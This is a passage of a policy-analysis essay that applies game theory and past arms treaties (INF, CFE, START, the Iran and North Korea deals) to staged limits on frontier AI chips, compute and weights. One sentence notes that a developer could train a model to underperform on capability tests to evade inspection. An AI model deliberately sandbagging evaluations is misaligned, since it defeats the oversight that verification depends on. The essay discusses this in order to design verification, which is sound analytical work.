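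The shutdown still kept North Korea from making about six bombs' worth of plutonium. The Yongbyon reactor can make about six kilograms a year, roughly enough for one bomb, and it was off from July 2007 until 2013, though inspectors were present for less than two of those years. The deal did nothing to limit uranium enrichment, which inspectors could not see.

The argument is much weaker for Iran. Inspectors found no enrichment above 5 percent from January 2014 until January 2021, more than two years after the American withdrawal. American officials estimated that, under the 2015 agreement, Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. By 2023 their estimate was under two weeks. Iran made its fastest progress after the deal broke down, although it could draw on research that the deal had allowed. Critics were right that the restraint was temporary,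 since the main limits on enrichment would have lasted only until 2031, but the American withdrawal ended it much sooner.

Bombing damaged Iran's plants far more than any agreement had, but it also ended the inspections. Just before the strikes of June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Iran has not said what happened to its highly enriched uranium, and inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since the strikes, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) reports that inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan last year. Any new schedule would have to start with a baseline declaration, which inspectors would now find much harder to check than in 2015.

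## When a staged schedule holds

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out the INF schedule to its last deadline, while the exchange with North Korea stopped with about a quarter of the fuel undelivered. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, has a fairly simple explanation for why some schedules last and others break down. Thomas Schelling worked out the central idea several years before he wrote about strategic stability.

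Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), imagined two people who each promise to send a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Once one has paid, the other can keep their own million. Both expect this, so neither pays. If they split the million into small payments and take turns, each can test the other while risking only one payment at a time. Someone who cheats saves one small payment but loses the trust that all the later payments depend on.

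Schelling also advised adversaries to practice on minor issues and to leave some open. He warned that if East and West ever settled everything except the final disposition of territory and arms, they might find it hard even to begin talks on that.

### The condition for each step

A schedule holds if, at every step, a government would gain no more by stopping after its rival has moved than it would lose by ending the process.

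Suppose a government would gain 10, in arbitrary units, by keeping its weapons after its rival disarms. If it disarms as agreed, it gets 6 from the deal and 3 from continuing relations, such as trade or talks on other weapons. The table shows the test at the last step, where a government has the least left to lose.

| Schedule | Gain from stopping | Value lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 10 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Fails |
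| Five equal steps | 2 | 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 | Holds |
| Five equal steps, no continuing relations | 2 | 1.2 | Fails |
| Last step carries 80 percent of both sums | 8 | 4.8 + 3 = 7.8 | Fails |

Dividing the exchange works here only because the value of continuing relations, 3, is not divided. Five steps cut both the temptation of 10 and the reward of 6 to a fifth, but a government that cheats at any step still loses the full 3. Without continuing relations, the temptation at the last step would exceed the reward however many equal steps there were.

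A failure at the last step also causes the earlier steps to fail. If both governments know that the fifth step will not happen, a government at the fourth step has only 1.2 to lose and 2 to gain by stopping, so it stops there. The same reasoning then applies to the third step and each step before it.

The size of the last step matters more than the number of steps. In this example, the last step can make up to 75 percent of the total value, while the first could make up to 90 percent, because a state that cheats at the start forfeits everything that follows. Large steps are therefore safer early on. However, value may not track warhead counts, since a state's last 200 warheads may matter more to it than the thousand before them.

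Money can sometimes make up the difference. An extra payment of 1, due only when the government disarms, would raise the 9 to 10 and make the single exchange work. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) models this kind of process, in which players commit to payments instead of giving up options.

Deng and Conitzer (2017), in *Disarmament Games*, found another way around the problem of a known last step. They used a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer that neither cheats than that both do. The players take turns lowering a cap on their own probability of cheating. If they know which reduction is the last, the player due to make it has no reason to do so, which removes the reason for each earlier reduction in turn.

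If a random draw after each step decides whether the process ends, neither player knows that a step is the last. Under Deng and Conitzer's formula, a one-third chance of ending after each step lets each player halve its cap every turn. With a one-half chance, each can cut its cap by at most a third, and with a two-thirds chance, no reduction is safe. Governments can leave the end of a process uncertain by planning further talks. The INF Treaty's reductions had a known end date, but by then the two governments were close to signing START I.

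### Steps that nobody can take back

A government can punish a broken trade deal by raising its own tariffs again. A government that has cut up its missiles cannot quickly reverse that step, so its main remaining penalty is to refuse the next reduction. *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models this problem with two players who choose a level of cooperation in each period and can never lower it. Lockwood and Thomas name disarmament as an application because complex weapons are hard to rebuild.

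The players have to approach full cooperation gradually, because if they moved to it at once, neither would have anything left to withhold. The schedule can have no final step, because a player would skip it.

In the simplest version, each unit of disarmament causes a fixed loss to the state that makes it and a larger fixed gain to its rival. The best schedule brings both sides to a share 1 − *a*^*t* of full disarmament after *t* steps. Here *a* is the loss divided by the gain, then divided by the weight each side gives the next period relative to the current one. If the loss is 1, the gain is 2 and the weight is 0.8, then *a* is 0.625. The first five steps take each side to 38, 61, 76, 85 and 90 percent, with the largest step first. With the same loss and gain, the two sides do not cooperate if the weight is 0.5 or less.

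Full disarmament is harder to reach if the benefit of further cuts fades gradually as the players approach it. Near the end, another mutual cut brings almost no benefit to either side, but a player still gains by skipping its own cut. The best schedule then stops short of full disarmament, although more patient players get closer. In another example, half of the benefit comes only when disarmament is complete, and the players never get there, however patient they are. Abolishing nuclear weapons might work this way if governments expected much of the extra safety to come from eliminating the last ones.

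Lockwood and Thomas also compared players who move together with players who take turns. In the simple version, the difference almost disappears if the players are patient enough. This suggests that who goes first matters much less in a long series of small steps than in the very large exchange the two governments discussed in 1946.

More surprisingly, a little reversibility helps. Being able to take back some cooperation increases the gain from cheating, but it also allows harsher punishment, which has the larger effect in the model. Under START I, for example, each side could put back warheads it had removed from its missiles. But the players in the model are identical and see every move immediately. A state that could cheat in secret might put its warheads back long before its rival knew there was anything to punish.

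### When stopping can be fatal

The arithmetic so far depends on the cheated side surviving and being able to respond, which it might not. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave each other alone than have a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise not to shoot. Expecting to deal with each other for years does not help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

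Fearon turned this into a condition for peace between states A and B. No peaceful bargain can last if striking first rather than second raises A's chance of winning a war by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as shares of what is at stake. If A would win 70 percent of the time by striking first and 40 percent by striking second, those costs must total at least 30 percent of the stakes for a bargain to last. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause war by themselves. He thought they more often narrow the range of bargains that both sides can accept.

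Protecting each side from a disarming attack gives the no-advantage principle a firmer basis than equal numbers do. A schedule can change the ratio between two arsenals without much danger, but it should not leave either side exposed to such an attack at any point.

Slow changes in strength can also lead to war. A state that expects to grow weaker may fight now, even if it does not expect an attack, because it fears the terms it will have to accept later. Suppose a war would hurt that state as much as losing two years' control of everything in dispute, and it values next year at 90 percent of this one. On Fearon's formula, it would attack if it expected its rival's chance of winning to rise from 50 to 60 percent. The rival could prevent this by giving up some of its new strength, as states did when they compensated one another for territorial gains. Powell (2006) argued that the same basic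 mechanism underlies preventive wars and attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first.

Fearon's later paper, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), models states that bargain over territory, where each piece of land makes its owner stronger. They avoid war as long as they can divide the land finely and each transfer changes the military odds only slightly. If the next piece lies across a river or a mountain range and would shift the odds suddenly, they may fight. An oversized last step in a disarmament schedule poses a similar danger.

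In the same model, however, a stronger state can take nearly everything from a weaker one if small gains greatly improve the odds of winning. The weaker state accepts the concessions one at a time, without a war or a broken promise. A schedule can therefore hold at every step and still ruin one side, so the parties need to examine where it ends as well as whether it is stable along the way.

It also matters which weapons the parties give up last. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) gives an example in which two players each have two weapons. Using the first raises the owner's payoff by 1 and lowers the opponent's by 2. Using the second also lowers the opponent's payoff by 2 but leaves the owner's unchanged. Player A gives up its first weapon, B gives up both of its weapons, and A then gives up its second. If B stopped after A's opening move, A could still retaliate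 with its second weapon, and B would end up worse off than under the deal. Gromyko's "nuclear umbrella" of 1962, which let each side keep a few missiles until late in the process, rested on similar reasoning.

Deng and Conitzer proved that when players can give up only whole weapons, deciding whether a suitable sequence of reductions exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. If players can give up fractions of weapons, they can reach any outcome that is good enough for both.

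### The treaties compared

| Schedule | Unit counted | Rule for unequal holdings | Length of stages | Gate | Reversibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American outline, 1962 | Each type of major weapon; troops | Proportional cuts; equal ceiling on troops | 3 years, 3 years, then open | Decision that the last stage is complete | Low | Never adopted |
| INF, 1987 | Missiles; warheads near the end | Equal ceiling, then zero | Deadlines at 18, 29 and 36 months | None | Low for missiles; warhead devices kept | Completed on time; treaty ended in 2019 |
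| CFE, 1990 | Five kinds of equipment | Percentage of the excess over equal ceilings | Deadlines at 16, 28 and 40 months | None | Low, except for equipment moved east | 95 percent done by the deadline; Russia left in 2023 |
| START I, 1991 | Delivery vehicles and counted warheads | Equal ceilings | Deadlines at 36, 60 and 84 months | None | Low for launchers; some warheads could go back | Completed on time |
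| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Mainly weight of agent | Same percentage for all | Deadlines at 3, 5, 7 and 10 years | None | Low | Russia 10 years late, United States 16 |
| North Korea, 2007 | No common unit | Unlike concessions | 60 days, then to the end of the year | Disputed | High for the plants | Collapsed in 2008 |
| Iran, 2015 | No common unit | Unlike concessions | 90 days, then up to 10 years | Inspectors' report | High for most concessions | First exchange completed; United States left in 2018 |

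The schedules that the parties completed on time, or nearly so, had fixed dates and no gates. That is weak evidence against gates, because negotiators tend to demand them when trust is lowest. The gate in the Iran deal worked, probably because it depended on a report from inspectors and no government had a vote. A gate is of little use if the two sides cannot tell when a step is finished. With North Korea, the parties had not agreed on who would decide whether a declaration was complete, and they disagreed about whether the step had happened at all.

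Schelling pointed out that parties often have to write a bargain in terms of something they can observe, even if it is not what they care about. The launcher counts of 1972 and the warhead counting rules of the INF and START treaties were compromises of this kind.

None of the completed nuclear schedules included the most dangerous step, giving up the last weapons, because both sides kept thousands of strategic warheads throughout. The 1962 plans would have gone to zero, so the later successes are weak evidence of whether those plans would have held.

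Penalties need to come in small sizes too. Schelling argued that a threat to end a whole agreement over a minor breach is hard to believe, while a small penalty for each small breach is more credible. He also noted that the side under threat can divide a violation into steps too small to provoke a response. Iran began breaching its nuclear limits one at a time in the summer of 2019, and European governments did not restore UN sanctions, an all-or-nothing remedy, until September 2025.

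### What changed after 1985

A better-designed schedule cannot make states value the deal or their continuing relations. Jacobson (1984) wrote *The Crisis in Arms Control* just after the Soviet Union had broken off talks on both intermediate-range and strategic weapons. He thought states were very unlikely to accept an agreement that significantly changed the distribution of military power between them. Even identical cuts could change it significantly. Giving up one division each would have removed more than 5 percent of the United States' 19 divisions and less than 1 percent of the Soviet Union's 191.

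Within seven years the Soviet Union had accepted far larger cuts than the other side in both the INF and CFE treaties. Both sides had already been drafting stages, ceilings and inspections by 1962, but Gorbachev valued the outcome differently. He did not think small military advantages mattered, so he was less tempted to cheat. He also wanted lower military spending and better relations with the West, so he had more to lose if the treaties failed.

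These values can fall again while a schedule is running. In January 2016 the American government thought Iran's restraint was worth the sanctions relief. By May 2018 a new president thought it was not, although the text of the agreement had not changed. Dividing a bargain into more steps reduces the temptation at each one, but may also prolong the process, giving governments more time to change their minds.

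### Whether schedules cause agreement

Some scholars think that states arm because of political disputes and have to settle them before they can disarm. *The Purposes of Arms Control* sets out this objection to disarmament. If this view is right, a schedule only records a settlement the governments have already reached. The history gives it a good deal of support. Negotiators failed for decades with much the same tools, then concluded the INF, CFE and START I treaties within five years of the Reykjavik summit. Governments also tend to sign schedules they expect to keep, so a high completion rate does not prove that the schedules made any difference.

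But two governments can want the same settlement and still be unable to carry it out. In Fearon's account, two states understand each other's motives perfectly and both prefer a peaceful bargain to war, but they cannot reach one if either would later exploit it. In the numerical example, both governments would rather have 9 than nothing. They fail to get it in a single exchange but succeed in five steps, even though the deal is worth the same to them. A schedule can therefore cause agreement when a bargain is worth having but too risky to carry out all at once.

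The objection also assumes that governments settle their disputes before they disarm, and START I is a partial counterexample. According to *Disarmament in History and at Present*, an essay from the Russian foreign-policy institute RIAC, the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed about American plans for missile defense. The Soviet Union declared that it could withdraw from START I if the United States broke or left the ABM Treaty, and the reductions went ahead.

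RIAC's essay adds that weapons influence politics as well as the reverse. It says Moscow was alarmed in 1983 by a NATO exercise and by the planned Pershing II missiles, which could have reached the Moscow area in about ten minutes, even though the political conflict was no worse than in the previous decade. If the essay is right, removing such missiles may have improved relations enough to make later treaties easier. The order of events fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that Gorbachev wanted all of the treaties.

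Russia's conduct on either side of the Urals is the closest thing to a controlled comparison. In the same years and with the same shortage of money, Russia largely met its inspected legal obligations in the west but fell far short of its political pledge for the east. This is decent evidence that binding, inspected obligations change behavior, but it does not show whether dividing them into stages has an effect of its own.

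*Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation* separates two problems that the debate tends to combine, since states must first agree on terms and then enforce them. A staged schedule mainly helps with enforcement. It may do little for the bargaining, and governments can even hold out longer for good terms when a deal is likely to last. The talks of 1962 and the fifteen years of MBFR failed over terms, before either side had any reductions to enforce. The objection is largely right in those cases, because the governments had not agreed on a bargain to divide into steps.

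## Whether frontier AI capability can be counted and reduced

A schedule for frontier AI would need a unit to count, as the arms treaties did. The main candidates are AI chips, training compute, model weights, test scores, and research staff. To work as well as missiles did under the INF Treaty, a unit must be countable by inspectors and give roughly equal power in equal amounts. A state must also be able to destroy it in front of witnesses and be unable to get it back quickly.

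| Unit | Can inspectors count it? | Do equal amounts mean equal power? | Can a state destroy it? | Does destruction last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Mostly, while few factories make them | Roughly | Yes | Only if production stops |
| Training compute | Indirectly, through chips and records | Less so as methods diverge | No; it can only limit future training | Not applicable |
| Model weights | No | No | One copy at a time | Nobody can verify it |
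| Test scores | Yes, if the developer cooperates | Only for the skills tested | No | Not applicable |
| Research staff | Partly | No | No; it can only reassign people | Their knowledge remains |

### Chips

Chips are the part of frontier AI capability most like missiles. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. The chips also need special memory and a packaging method that joins it to the processor. Epoch AI found that four chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of both in 2025. Inspectors could therefore count most new chips at a few factory gates, much as American inspectors watched the missile plant at Votkinsk.

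Chips already sold are harder to count. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every type into equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, by comparing the peak number of operations each can perform per second. A Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. The world's total had passed 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. But chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and the high end of a typical estimate is about twice the low end.

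A handful of large technology companies own most AI chips, which makes the chips easier to count. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a list of owners would not show who was training what. Its figure for China also leaves out smuggled chips.

The H100-equivalent is a nominal rating, like the warhead counts in START I. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity measured in operations had grown only 2.6-fold. A state with newer chips may therefore be stronger than another state with the same number of H100-equivalents.

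A crew can shred a chip as easily as it can cut up a missile, and replacing the chip requires one of the most complex factories in the world. But chips also run search engines, advertising and office software, so a state that destroys them gives up far more than a military advantage. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, suggests that as a last resort states could switch off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. States could reverse this about as easily as North Korea reversed its shutdown of the Yongbyon nuclear site.

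Destroying chips would achieve little unless production stopped first. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If that rate had always applied, 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold would have been sold in the past twelve months. If governments destroyed half the world's chips but left the factories running, new production would replace the lost computing power in a little over five months. A schedule for chips would have to ban production from the first day, as the INF Treaty did.

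States could also shrink the baseline in advance, as the Soviet Union did when it moved tanks beyond the Urals. Barnett warns that a government expecting restrictions might stockpile chips and that many states would not want foreign inspectors in military data centers.

### Training compute

Analysts usually estimate the compute used to train a language model by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations to train.

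The computation used to train a model cannot be reduced after the fact. A state can only promise that its next models will use less. A limit on training compute therefore works more like a limit on missile tests than a cut in missiles, because it leaves existing models as they are.

Inspectors who know where the chips are can calculate the most computation anyone could have used for training. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100, then 10,000 chips need 29 days to reach 10^25 operations and 1,000 chips need about 290. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that known data centers did the work their owners declared and checking that there are no hidden ones. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until engineers have made substantial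 progress on them. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers could start sooner.

### Weights, scores and staff

Model weights are the worst unit to count in a reduction schedule. According to Barnett, the best models that anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread a model across many machines and save versions along the way. A developer that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know the total has fallen by one, because a missile can be in only one place, but watching someone erase a set of weights tells them nothing about how many copies are left.

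Even deleting every copy of a model's weights would leave the training data, the code and the people who wrote it. Iran, which had kept its engineers, needed about a year to rebuild its uranium stock. An AI developer might rebuild faster, because better methods would by then have made the same model cheaper to train. Policing weights also means monitoring much smaller sites, because a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

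Test scores come closer to what governments care about. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows how to place models evaluated on different tests on a single scale of capability. But a model that leads overall can trail in a particular skill. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's overall index, but Claude led by 167 to 164 in software engineering. Two governments could disagree about which model was stronger, just as American officials in 1963 disagreed about how to weigh missiles against soldiers.

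A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned SS-20 from a permitted SS-25 by measuring neutrons, but that no comparable measurement exists for AI.

One advantage of counting researchers is that, in Barnett's view, so few people can advance the frontier that a government would struggle to recruit them for a secret project unnoticed. But it is unclear whom to count. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites growth of about 140 percent a year in the headcount of AI laboratories, but only 23 percent for research and engineering staff across the sector. Reductions would also be hard to enforce, because researchers can emigrate and would keep what they know.

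AI is also starting to do some of researchers' work. Between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's programming tool Codex finished very demanding pieces of code rose from 2 percent to 8 percent. Epoch AI interprets this as a sign that AI is helping them. If the trend continues, a cap on the number of researchers will limit research less and less.

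### Halving a limit while algorithms improve

Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and a year later they halve the limit to 5 × 10^24. If training methods have become three times as efficient in that year, training at the new limit is equivalent to using 1.5 × 10^25 operations with the original methods. The effective compute allowed per model has then risen by half, even if both states comply with the cut.

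To hold effective compute constant, the states have to divide the limit by the efficiency gain. If efficiency triples each year, the limit has to fall to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. Effective compute falls only if the limit is set below those figures.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training. Anson Ho, who worked on that study, now thinks the rate is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

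| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute under the halved limit after one year | Limit that holds effective compute at 10^25 after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end) | 1 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 10 times (best guess) | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^23 |
| 50 times (high end) | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^23 | 4 × 10^21 |

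By Ho's best guess, the halved limit would allow five times as much effective compute as the original one, and the limit would have to fall by 90 percent a year to hold capability constant. The uncertainty is an even bigger problem for a treaty. After two years, the right limit could be anywhere from 2.5 × 10^24 to 4 × 10^21, a 625-fold range, so negotiators could not write a reliable timetable of cuts in advance.

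Other estimates cover a similar range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates about sixfold a year, with results ranging from no gain to fiftyfold. One method in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the sixtyfold figure in the title, though the author's overall guess is twentyfold. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favors an international halt to frontier AI development.) Gundlach's estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* is much lower, at about 1.6-fold.

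These studies measure different things. Gundlach held the training data and model size fixed, while Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the improvement. MIRI's figure describes how fast the resources needed to match an existing level of capability fall. Catching up can take little compute because of *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. A state under a tight limit could also use distillation as long as it had access to a stronger model.

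The table may exaggerate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the most important improvements of the past decade help mainly in large training runs. Together they gave roughly a 3,000-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets, but the gain could be as little as twentyfold at 10^16 operations. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* infers that measured progress would have been much slower if compute had not been growing. If so, lowering a limit on compute would also slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the limit.

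The evidence for this is thin because the experiments were small and the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. It also may not apply to better data. Ho observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Better algorithms also change what inspectors have to look for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, with a threefold efficiency gain each year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. At Ho's tenfold rate, it would need 100. A hidden cluster of chips therefore becomes more useful as training methods improve, unlike an undeclared missile, which does not improve in storage.

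Proportional cuts lose their main advantage if the two sides improve at different speeds. Suppose State A has 900,000 chips and State B has 300,000. If each gives up a third, they have 600,000 and 200,000, and A keeps its threefold lead in chips. But if A's methods become twice as efficient during the stage and B's become six times as efficient, the two states end up level.

### How fast others catch up

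Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, while the developers of closed models keep theirs private. The time open models take to match closed ones roughly indicates how long a restriction on a few leading companies would remain effective.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the general capability of open and closed models on 3 December. The best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at 4.4 months in September, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

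The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a similar result in October using a different index.

These gaps do not measure how fast weights leak, because the developers of open models train their own models, using large clusters, published research and sometimes the output of closed models. They would probably take longer if states controlled the chips. The comparisons also start from the day a closed model went on sale, and its developer may have had it privately for some time before that.

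Still, a limit that bound only today's leading companies would probably gain less than a year. At the present pace, anyone could download a model as capable as today's best public ones well before the end of an 18-month stage like the one the INF Treaty set for shorter-range missiles. No later stage could undo this. AISI notes that once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards and permanently share copies.

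### Capability added after training

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, showed how much capability developers can add after pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have with ten times the training compute. OpenAI then used less compute to train GPT-5 than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A treaty would therefore have to count the compute used in every stage of training. It would still miss the capability a user gains by running a finished model for longer.

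AISI tested how far running a model for longer can make up for weaker capability. It gave models up to 100 million tokens each to work through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, so running for longer did not make up for the weaker model in this test. A full run cost about $46 for GLM-5.2 and $85 for Opus, a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

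Chips are a better unit than training compute in this respect because a limit on chips covers both training and use. Thousands of agents working around the clock need a large data center, which inspectors would already be watching, but a single agent looking for one software flaw does not need one.

It is also harder to guarantee that steps are small with AI than with missiles. The models of Schelling and Fearon rely on dividing a bargain finely enough that no single step decides the outcome. A state's hundredth missile adds about as much as its ninety-ninth, but a slightly larger AI model might be the first that can do AI research on its own. Progress would then keep accelerating if efficiency more than doubled each time total research effort doubled, because the improved AI would contribute more research than the last round required, and each round would come faster than the one before.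 If efficiency improved by less than that, the process would fade.

Existing estimates fall on both sides of that line. Ho leans against an explosion because new methods seem to need more training compute before they help, but gives about a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year once AI can do the research. A July 2026 report published by Epoch AI adds another possible limit, the difficulty of dividing work among millions of artificial researchers.

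Barnett stresses that nobody can tell what a model will be able to do before training it, so governments may recognize a point of no return only after passing it. Epoch AI's overall index has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in cyber capability from two models in April 2026. Changing the compute limit in small steps therefore does not guarantee small changes in capability.

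### Is compute a good enough proxy?

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends compute as a practical though indirect measure of risk, because it is objective, developers of frontier models cannot do without it, and a limit applies before anyone has built the dangerous model. The paper proposes that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This would correct for better algorithms without anyone having to predict them. But the panel would have a good deal of power, and rival governments would have to agree on its members.

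There is solid evidence that compute matters most at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier over that period. Improvements in method shared by all developers were equivalent to only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) also found that the best performance developers can reach after all stages of training rises consistently with compute.

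But those results come from comparing models with vastly different amounts of compute. Two states under an equal ceiling would use about the same amount, so any difference in capability would come from data, methods and skill. Mertens and colleagues found that compute efficiency varied about 40-fold between models near the top of the range and models near the bottom, even after allowing for the developer and the release date. That figure includes small and specialized models, so two well-funded national programs would probably differ less. Even a fivefold difference would be proportionally larger than any lead in the INF or CFE tables.

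In the same study, the compute that major developers needed to reach one modest score fell 50-fold in roughly two years, so a fixed limit on compute quickly goes out of date.

The two positions are closer than they look, because most people who want compute limits accept that the limits will become less effective over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect models trained at their proposed limit to keep getting more capable, so they would also restrict research. Barnett agrees and adds that new ways of training one model across many small sites could let a state avoid the monitored data centers altogether.

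Limiting compute is therefore a reasonable way to stop the largest training runs for some years, provided that chips stay scarce and the limit keeps falling. It is a much worse way to keep two rivals level, as the no-advantage principle requires. Cutting a state's chips would limit the size of its next model and the number of copies of its existing models it could run, but those existing models would be as capable as before.

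## Pausing frontier AI first: what a freeze would lock in

Nobody can yet write a reliable timetable of cuts for AI, so most proposals begin with a freeze. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AI above a given level of capability. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which wants an international pause under a treaty that China also signs.

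Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies in September to slow down. On 6 December he backed a "truly global, verifiable pause that included China", as quoted in The News International's *Anthropic CEO’s global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reports that he thought the chances of such a pause were very low but that it could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

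Chinese and American critics make opposite objections to a freeze. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in China's state-backed Global Times, cites Chinese experts who think a slowdown is meant to preserve the American lead. It also cites Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, who says a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. Both objections could be right only if they apply to different freezes.

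### What stops and what continues

| What stops | What continues | Who probably gains |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's capability, at its own present level | Chip purchases | The leader, although a follower that cheated could overtake it sooner each year |
| Capability above the leader's present level | The follower's progress up to that level | The follower |
| Very large training runs | Better methods, copying and smaller runs | The follower |
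| Growth in chip stocks | Training and research on existing chips | The leader, unless the follower pools its chips |
| Research | Chip purchases and the use of existing models | The leader, if anyone can check |

A ban on going beyond the leader's present level sets the same ceiling for both sides, so the follower could legally catch up. People who call for a pause often don't specify whether they mean this or a freeze of each side at its own current level.

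A freeze on chips would preserve the ratio between two countries' stocks but not necessarily the ratio between their best projects. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects China to be only three to six months behind even if the United States has five times the compute, because both countries divide their chips among many users. It estimates that Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and China's DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If American companies held 75 percent of all chips and Chinese companies 15 percent, China could build a project with as many chips as Google without breaking the freeze, by putting all of its chips into that project.

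China would still have reason to dislike a chip freeze. TIME points out that China produces more energy than the United States but is short of chips. A freeze would make that shortage permanent, leaving China with too few chips to make use of its energy advantage.

Export controls matter just as much. In his September essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). If a pause covered only models and the controls stayed in place, the United States could keep adding chips faster than China and be better placed when the pause ended. If the controls were lifted, China could use the pause to buy the chips it lacks. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable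 factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would benefit commercially from a lasting American lead, so Beijing has some reason to be suspicious, but the argument about chips may still be correct.

### How a follower catches up

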